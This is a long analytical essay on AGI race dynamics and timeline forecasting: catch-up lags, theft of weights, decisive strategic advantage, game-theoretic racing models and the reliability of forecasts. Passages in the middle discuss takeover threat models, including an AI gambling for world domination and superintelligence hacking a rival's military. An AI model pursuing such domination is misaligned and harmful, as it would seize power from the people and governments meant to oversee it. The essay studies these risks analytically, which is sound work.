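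The 80% figure changes the earlier example. If the leader's advances keep spreading as before, the follower speeds up as the gap widens, and after six months the gap is about 18 months instead of 24. If the leader hides everything, the follower slows to a fifth of its old pace, and the gap grows to about 29 months over the same period. A company that builds a superhuman AI researcher and keeps it in-house would therefore extend its lead both by doing research faster and by giving its rivals less to copy.

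Theft could remove most of the gap at once. If the leader is working at four times the old pace and a spy steals model weights that are two months old, the thief's lag falls from 24 months of progress at the old pace to eight. Aschenbrenner warns that a thief willing to take more risks could then reach superintelligence first. But a thief with fewer chips than the leader would probably start falling behind again.

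Years before *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that spying won't speed up along with research, because the people who leak or steal secrets will still be people, working in much the same companies and governments. If stealing a secret always takes two months, faster research leaves the stolen secret further out of date. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States. AI weights are easier to use than bomb designs, however, because the thief doesn't have to produce plutonium.

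He also explains how one project could get far ahead without outproducing the rest of the world. Suppose that each month everyone else publishes 100 innovations, the leading project makes five that it keeps secret, and the second project makes four that it keeps secret. Both projects can use the 100, so the gap between them depends only on the secret ones. After two years, the leader is 24 innovations ahead, even though it produced a small fraction of the total. The gap grows faster if each innovation makes the next one easier to find.

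### When would a lead be decisive?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough to let their holder dominate the world, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* recounts. He compares how long takeoff lasts with how far apart the leading projects are. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the second starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. If it lasts months or a few years, either could happen.

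Bostrom tabulated past races for strategically important technologies to judge how far apart competing projects usually are. The table below covers races of the same kind, with lags calculated from the dates of first tests, launches or deployments.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 months or 3 years |
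| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 or February 1962 | Under 1 month or 10 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | About 5 years |

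Two of the historical lags depend on what counts as the same achievement, since the first Soviet hydrogen bomb used a more limited design than the American one, and the first American in space didn't go into orbit. Current lags in AI are well within the historical range. By Bostrom's reasoning, a takeoff of a few weeks, unlike one of ten years, would usually leave one project with no close competitor.

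None of these leads allowed its holder to rule the world. America had the only atomic bombs for four years, and it proposed international control of nuclear technology instead of attacking. Stalin rejected the plan because America's allies could have outvoted him. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks much of what makes people hold back wouldn't apply to an AI. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might accept a similar gamble.

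America might not have succeeded if it had tried. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion hosted by Katja Grace (2014), a reader objected that the Soviet Union had already survived losing a very large part of its territory and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany, so losing a few cities wouldn't have crippled it.

Grace makes a more basic objection to Bostrom's argument. Until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world must then be improving at a similar rate, which makes it harder for one project to get far ahead early.

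The economist Robin Hanson has argued since his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that this will remain true for much longer. He thinks useful innovation consists mostly of many small improvements spread over many firms, which trade and copy them, so a single project is very unlikely to outgrow everyone else. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* applies similar reasoning to electricity, which made Edison rich but didn't let his country rule the others. Kokotajlo's example of hoarded innovations partly answers this argument, since a project can stay ahead of the world without outproducing it. But the project has to keep its secrets, and AI companies have managed that for only a few months at a time.

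In Grace's discussion, Christiano argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still not dominate the world economy, because it would have only a modest fraction of world output. He also thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to steal everyone else's. Today's companies are starting from a much higher level, with Anthropic's annualized revenue at $67 billion. But world output is about 1,700 times that, at around $115 trillion a year, and governments would notice a company closing that gap.

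Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no country can be confident of winning, because it can't know what its rival has built or stolen, or how new weapons would perform in war. Chinese hackers, for example, were inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered them in 2023. He adds that becoming confident would itself be dangerous, because a nuclear-armed country that believed it was about to lose for good might use nuclear weapons. It might, for example, explode one high above the coast to destroy electronics in data centres hundreds of kilometres inland.

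RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller also warn against racing on the assumption that the first country to build AGI would have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which describes a simple model of two competing blocs, suggests that a country might gain such an advantage by deploying AI and building infrastructure faster, even if its rival has equally good AI models. If so, the first country to build superintelligence might not benefit the most.

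### How many years ahead is far enough?

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He puts the coalition's lead at 20 to 30 years and thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive.

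Kokotajlo arrives at a similar figure using chess's Elo ratings, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He claims that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country would have had those odds of beating the whole world of 30 years earlier. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it did then, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a 30-year one. At 100 times the speed, a lead of less than four months would be enough. He puts the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more even if takeoff is gradual, though he isn't very confident in his argument.

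For a six-month lead to be worth 30 years, technology would have to advance 60 times as fast. METR's estimate of the current speedup at Anthropic is about two times, and it applies to AI models, while tanks, ships and missile defences still have to be built in factories. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) adds that a leader may hit a bottleneck while others catch up, and that even a leader able to hack a rival's system needs time to take control of it.

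Hacking is the main exception, because it needs no factories. Aschenbrenner thinks the first superintelligences might be able to shut down a rival's military this way, and that a lead of a few months could then be decisive. If software alone is enough, it matters a great deal which company is first by a few months, but if domination requires mass-produced weapons, it matters more which country has the factories.

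### Three types of intelligence explosion

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought make a related distinction in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). AI could speed up its own progress by writing better software, by designing better chips, or by building more chips. A software intelligence explosion uses only better software, an AI-technology explosion adds better chip technology, and a full-stack explosion adds chip production as well.

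The last two columns of the table are rough inferences from the state of the supply chain.

| Type | What AI improves | Time for one round of improvement | Who and where it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms and training data | Days to months | The company with the best model, using existing data centres, most of them American |
| AI technology | Software and chip technology | Months to years | Companies that work closely with Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so America and its allies |
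| Full-stack | Software, chip technology and chip production | Years at first, less as robots take over construction | Countries with factories, raw materials and electricity, above all China |

If superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2028, it will almost certainly come from improvements in software, because a new chip takes a couple of years to reach data centres and a new factory takes longer. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries.

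Which type occurs depends largely on whether *r*, Davidson's measure of how much software gains from research, is above 1. If it is, today's leading company could get far ahead before anyone else can build a factory. If it isn't, further acceleration has to come from better or more chips, so superintelligence probably arrives later. China's manufacturing and electricity would then matter more, and Taiwan and the Netherlands could slow the process by withholding chips or the machines that make them.

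Even if the software feedback loop is slow, an explosion could still happen later. Robots could build chip factories and power stations, and so produce the chips to run more robots. This growth could start gradually and become very fast. A forecaster who expects software progress to fizzle out should therefore move some probability to China as well as to later dates.

### Does racing bring the date forward?

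So far the date has affected who builds superintelligence. The effect could also run the other way, since close rivals might hurry one another.

Root models the United States and China as players in a series of games. In the simplest one, both countries would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by choosing sabotage, whatever the other does, so both choose it. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which a breakthrough in AGI might make possible), repeated rounds, and pre-emptive strikes. In the model, each addition makes the competition more intense.

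Mutual sabotage, however, would probably delay superintelligence, because each country would be damaging the other's work. Competition would bring the date forward only if the extra money and haste sped up the work more than sabotage slowed it. Mazarr argues that sabotage is impractical. If he is right, countries would have to compete mainly by spending more and taking more risks.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND study, model the choice between hurrying and being careful. The first country to build AGI gets a payoff of *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country hurries, both lose *c* because the result is more dangerous. A careful country facing one that hurries has a probability *x* of being first, which is less than one half. When both make the same choice, each has an even chance. If the other country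 is careful, hurrying pays whenever

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *A* is 100, *B* is 20, *x* is 0.2 and *c* is 10. The left side is 24, so hurrying is worthwhile. The table shows one country's expected payoffs.

| | The other country is careful | The other country hurries |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 60 | 26 |
| It hurries | 74 | 50 |

Each country does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry and get 50, although both would have got 60 by being careful. If *c* rises to 30, a country does better by being careful if it expects its rival to be careful (60 against 54), but by hurrying if it expects its rival to hurry (30 against 6). Both countries can therefore understand the danger and still race because neither trusts the other to be careful.

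The danger doesn't stop a country from racing if its rival hurries, because it will suffer the loss *c* either way. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same in a model of when to deploy AGI. If a catastrophe would harm both players equally whoever caused it, the loss cancels out of each player's decision about when to deploy. Both deploy too early, even if they care about their own ruin, because neither counts the other's loss.

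Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly. In each round there is a probability *p* that nobody builds AGI, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If each country has to keep its strategy until the end, being careful is stable when

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × ((0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*,

where *C* is what a country earns per round when both are careful, and *F* is what it earns if it alone hurries. With *c* at 10 again, the second bracket is 14. If *p* is 0.9, being careful has to earn only about 1.6 more per round than hurrying. If *p* is 0.5, it has to earn 14 more. Countries that think AGI is close therefore have a stronger reason to hurry than countries that think it is decades away. In practice, *C* may well be smaller than *F*, because the company with the best model gets more customers. When that is so, being careful isn't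 stable at *c* = 10, however distant AGI is.

In this model, hurrying changes who builds AGI first and how dangerous the result is, but not when it arrives, because *p* stays the same whatever the countries do. Hurrying would affect the date if the chance of success depended on effort. If careful countries had a 10% chance of building AGI each year and hurrying doubled it to 20%, the average wait would fall from ten years to five. Combined with the previous result, this produces a loop in which a belief that AGI is near makes countries hurry, and hurrying brings it nearer.

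Several other assumptions are doubtful, including that being first is worth much more than being second. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, Furman compares frontier models to ever-faster cars, arguing that a few users, such as cybersecurity specialists, need the fastest, but a much slower one will do for everyone else. If copying raised *B* from 20 to 80, the incentive to hurry would fall from 24 to 6, below the cost of 10, and mutual caution would become stable. Leaks could therefore weaken the incentive to race, even though they help the follower catch up, while strict secrecy and export controls could strengthen it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further, arguing that racing is usually in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's, because even the country that builds AGI first is less likely to gain a decisive advantage than it seems.

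The two countries aren't in the same position either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives the leader and the follower different odds. A leader can pause from a position of strength, while a follower is tempted to cut corners to catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that whoever is most willing to abandon safety may build superintelligence first. On this view, a close race should slightly raise the chance that a less cautious developer wins, even one that starts with a weaker model.

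Companies make many of the decisions that these models assign to countries. Three American companies are much closer to one another in the race than to their Chinese rivals, so an agreement between the American and Chinese governments wouldn't stop them from hurrying unless it also bound the companies. Hurrying doesn't always save time, either. Abraham and colleagues note that it could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that slows development. The Hugging Face break-in, for instance, led OpenAI to pause some of its training.

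## Why are the forecasts so uncertain?

Kokotajlo and Lifland publish new forecasts every few months, so readers can see how much their dates change. The table shows the date by which each gave even odds of an Automated Coder.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

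By November, both thought that a SAR, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's date had therefore moved at least four years in ten months. Better data would have prevented some of that movement, but several causes of the uncertainty have little to do with data.

### What better data could fix

Vague milestones are mostly a problem of wording. A company has a SAR when it would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the world's best human ones, but no company will get rid of either group to find out. Suppose a company does 100 units of research a month, and its AI alone could do 40, while the best human researchers alone could do 30. The company has a SAR because 40 is more than 30, even though it would lose 60% of its research by dismissing its staff. A visitor who saw how busy the staff were might conclude that it didn't have one. More data would improve the guesses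 of 40 and 30, but agreeing on who decides whether a company has a SAR, and what evidence they need, would help more.

Hidden evidence is, in principle, the easiest problem to fix. In August 2026, AI Futures' most aggressive model put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at less than 4%. By then, Anthropic's private risk report had a central estimate just below twofold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So some of the evidence that surprised forecasters in November already existed when they made their August forecasts.

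Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper. That would help but wouldn't settle everything. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

Small errors in a growth rate can move a forecast date by a year. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that AI's boost to coding speed had risen from 1.25-fold to fourfold in seven months. Subtracting one from each figure, as AI Futures does, gives a doubling time of about two months. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was unusually far above the trend. Kokotajlo used five months, partly because other researchers he respects thought growth was slower. The dates below are when the boost would reach 20-fold, starting from twofold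 in August 2026.

| Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| 2 months | Spring 2027 |
| 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 5 months | May 2028 |

If the staff had said 1.5 instead of 1.25 in the first survey, the doubling time would have been 2.7 months instead of two. Repeating the same careful measurement for several years would greatly reduce this kind of error, which matters even more in long forecasts. In her 2020 report, Cotra was roughly right about spending and chip prices but assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year. The true figure was closer to 200%. Over ten years, algorithms become 14 times as efficient at the first rate and 59,000 times as efficient at the second.

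### What data can't settle in time

Nobody knows where the limits of the feedback loop are, and most of the evidence will come only from running it. Suppose two companies each double the efficiency of their AI software in six months, but Davidson's *r* is 1.3 for the first, so its progress can keep accelerating, and 0.7 for the second, so its progress slows. The first company finishes its second doubling 11 months after the start, and the second company finishes after 14. With noisy measurements, an observer might need most of a year to tell the two apart, and by then it might be too late to react.

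AI Futures has had trouble with these limits too. In August, its forecasters changed their model so that better software took effect only after a training run, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. By November, they were trying to explain why the model's forecasts had been too slow. A company could learn about these limits sooner by giving similar research teams different numbers of chips and comparing their results.

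Political choices are harder still to forecast from data. Forecasters can study how governments reacted to earlier dangers, but nobody has yet made the decisions they are trying to predict. In August, AI Futures clarified that its dates assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible. Whether they will depends on a few people who disagree. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, while Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it, according to The Indian Express.

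Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. In May 2025, a month after *AI 2027* came out, US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it when discussing an AI arms race with China in an interview, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which cites The Guardian. A forecast of an early date could make officials race, which might bring the date forward. It could also persuade them to slow down, which Lifland and colleagues want. They published their November dates with an appeal for a pause, and if it succeeds, a SAR probably won't arrive in 2027.

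A forecaster can try to allow for this. Suppose the chance of a SAR in 2027 would be 60% if nobody read the forecast, and that it falls by three percentage points for every ten points in the published probability *p*. The forecast is accurate only if

*p* = 0.6 − 0.3*p*,

which gives *p* ≈ 46%. If readers respond by racing instead, and the chance rises by one point for every ten published, the answer is 67%. Nobody knows which way readers would respond or how strongly, so it is more useful to publish the 60%, say that it assumes no reaction, and forecast the reaction separately.

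### How good have the forecasts been?

*AI 2027* made many checkable predictions, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The result depended on the averaging method. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By July, newer data had raised the main figure to about 75%.

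Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, objected that the average hid the most important result. AI Futures itself estimated that the boost AI gave to people's work was only 17% of what the scenario predicted, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction kept the average up. A reply to the article pointed out that the leading companies' revenue, then at 80% of the prediction, had since surpassed it.

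In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's acceleration of research, a closely related quantity, was five months ahead of the scenario. Some of this large change within a year is probably real, because the models improved a lot, but some may be due to METR's use of evidence and methods that weren't available for the first grading. The quantity that matters most for a SAR is still one of the hardest to measure.

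If METR is right, the 4% forecast was a worse miss, and the model's ranges were probably too narrow. One surprise is weak evidence of this, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25. But the forecast was for one of the main quantities the model was built to predict, it covered less than three months, and the event was even less likely in the other forecasters' versions of the model.

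People who relied on public evidence had good reason to be cautious. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. Mythos was only one data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might have explained it.

Experts who forecast much later dates have instead underestimated progress on benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent results show that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In a tournament it ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in July 2025. Progress on benchmarks in 2025 was slower than *AI 2027* predicted but faster than many experts expected.

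On Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and July 2026, even though models were improving quickly. This may reflect the question's rules more than AI progress, because the date moves later if nobody runs the tests that the question requires.

These errors don't suggest a simple correction, such as adding two years to every forecast. *AI 2027* predicted more progress in 2025 than occurred, and in January 2026 The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that AI Futures had delayed its forecast for superintelligence to 2034. Readers who then discounted AI Futures' dates would have been even more surprised in November than the forecasters were.

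Frequent revisions aren't a fault in themselves, since forecasters should change their minds when they learn something. But nobody should be able to predict which way the next revision will go. If a forecaster starts with a probability *p* and revises it until the answer is known, the squares of all the changes should add up, on average, to

*p*(1 − *p*).

If a forecast starts at 50%, its squared changes should add up to 0.25 on average. A forecaster who goes to 80%, back to 50%, up to 80% again and then to 100% has a total of 0.31. Totals that high on many questions would show that the forecaster overreacts to news. AI Futures has revised only a few related dates, far too few to tell whether it overreacts or the evidence really did change direction.

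### The first Soviet atomic bomb

American officials faced a similar question in the 1940s, when they tried to predict how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. The government has since declassified many of their estimates.

| Date | Who made the estimate | When the bomb would be ready |
|---|---|---|
| September 1944 | Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science | Any capable country could catch up in three or four years |
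| October 1946 | Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| July 1948 | The CIA's director, in a memo to President Truman | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| September 20, 1949 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, three weeks before the CIA issued the last of these estimates. The "most probable" date was nearly four years too late, and even the "earliest" date was about ten months too late. On September 3, before the CIA issued that estimate, an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the test. Truman announced the test on September 23.

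The intelligence agencies named the right country but got the date wrong, largely because of facts hidden from them. Spies had given Soviet scientists the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the Soviet Union had found more uranium than the Americans thought it could. The 1949 estimate also repeated the dates from 1948, so the agreement between the two estimates wasn't further evidence for those dates.

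Bush and Conant did much better, perhaps because they knew the technical work well, though such knowledge didn't guarantee a good forecast. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, knew the work at least as well and thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb.

The comparison is most useful for predicting how soon China would have a SAR after an American company built one, because in both cases the follower knows that the goal is achievable and may be able to steal much of the method. It is less useful for predicting the first SAR, because nobody has yet shown that today's methods can produce one. A company could also build a SAR without outsiders noticing, whereas a bomb test is unmistakable and leaves dust in the air.

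### Who gains from an early or a late date?

Fast progress is good news for a company about to sell shares, and METR published its findings about Anthropic less than two weeks before the company priced its IPO. But the timing may be a coincidence. McCandlish says, in a statement reprinted by ETV Bharat, that the work with METR began earlier in the year because Anthropic expected progress to keep speeding up.

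METR is funded by donations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but it depends on AI companies for access to their models.

Campaigners for a pause benefit from early dates, since people are less likely to support a pause over something 30 years away. The AI Futures Project both forecasts and campaigns. In December 2025 it published later dates even though they were awkward for its cause, which is a reason to trust it more.

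Sceptics have reputations and businesses to protect. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience, called *AI 2027* "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo", so changing his mind would be embarrassing. LeCun's new company will do better if language models stall. Huang's company would sell fewer chips in a slowdown.

A forecaster can have any of these motives and still be right. It is more useful to check whether the forecaster has ever published something inconvenient, as Greenblatt did when he admitted his mistake about this year's speed-up.

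Shared sources are a larger problem than motives, because they affect honest forecasters too. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time partly reflects the views of Lifland and Greenblatt. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave a little weight to company researchers who said that automated AI research was coming soon. In November, AI Futures and Greenblatt revised their forecasts in the same direction because of METR's report. Before that, they had all been wrong in the same way, and Mowshowitz points out that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either.

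If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts is only as good as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.6, that is about 1.6. Even a thousand such forecasters would be worth fewer than two independent ones. A new forecaster who uses different evidence can therefore add more than dozens who have all read the same METR report.

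### Why do so few forecasts name a builder or a place?

Forecasters can estimate a date by extending a trend, but they have no similar trend for predicting who will win. The early surveys of AGI projects listed the candidates without giving odds. Companies also merge, as xAI and SpaceX did, which may make a forecast about one of them ambiguous. The winner might never disclose which data centres it used.

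Forecasts of the winner are also hard to score. Forecasts of the date can be checked against earlier milestones, which is how AI Futures could grade *AI 2027* long before 2027, but there will be only one first superintelligence. Suppose a good forecaster gives the eventual winner a 40% chance and a weaker one gives it 30%. The result favours the better forecaster by only four to three. Reaching odds of 20 to one would take about ten such races, so scores from a single race would mostly reflect luck. Forecasters could practise on more frequent contests, such as which company will lead the ECI in six months, though that skill might not carry over.

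A good forecasting question also has to specify in advance how to resolve unclear cases. For the questions below, we assume a panel of three outside evaluators who can inspect companies' internal models and decide by majority vote.

| | Question | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| When | On what date did the first SAR exist? | The panel gives the date when the system first met the test, even if it was still secret. If there is none by the end of 2035, the answer is "after 2035". |
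| Who | Which organisation trained it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceX, a Chinese company, a government or another organisation? | Whoever controlled the final training run counts, and a stolen copy counts for the original developer. If a listed company has been bought, its original name still counts. If there is no SAR by the end of 2035, nobody is scored. |
| Where | Which country's data centres performed the most operations in the final training run? | Reinforcement learning counts, earlier experiments don't. The location of the chips decides, whoever owns them. If the panel can't establish it within two years, nobody is scored. |

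No such panel exists, and if one did, its members could still disagree about whether a system met the test. But forecasters would at least be predicting the same thing.

### Measurements that could narrow the range

A new measurement is most useful when people who disagree expect it to give different results. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters which results would change their minds about a threefold acceleration. Experts and superforecasters agreed that it wouldn't be very informative if models beat people at day-long research tasks on a benchmark called RE-Bench, because many already expected models to max it out by 2027. They disagreed about stronger evidence, so even good data might not bring the two groups together. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts would think a threefold acceleration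 more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

Requiring developers to report the compute they use would help most in forecasting who would build superintelligence and where. The European Union requires developers to notify the European Commission when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations. In 2023, President Biden ordered American developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Reports would be more useful to forecasters if they also gave the compute used for experiments and the country where the chips were located. They would show which organisations had enough compute to train a leading model, but a secret project wouldn't file one.

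OpenAI has published a series of perplexity figures for its base models, which are models that have learned to predict text but haven't yet had further training. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*ᵢ at each of *N* places in a text, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that always gives the correct token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right, but a large and varied text always leaves something to predict.

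Perplexity, combined with compute reports, could show how quickly algorithms are improving. Suppose tripling the compute cuts the avoidable part of the prediction error by 10% with the old algorithms. If a new model uses the same compute as an old one and has 19% less avoidable error, the new algorithms have the same effect as two triplings, or nine times as much compute. The comparison works only if the company tests every model on the same text and keeps that text out of the training data. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent progress.

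Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who could see both kinds of data and much more. McCandlish says METR's project was separate from this promise but shows why evaluators are a good idea, since reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture.

METR could disclose whether its conclusions depended on redacted evidence, but not the evidence itself. Evaluators would be more useful to outside forecasters if each company agreed in advance not to redact a few figures, such as benchmark scores for its best internal model. If OpenAI and Google released the same figures every three months, forecasters could find out during 2027 whether the acceleration was limited to Anthropic.
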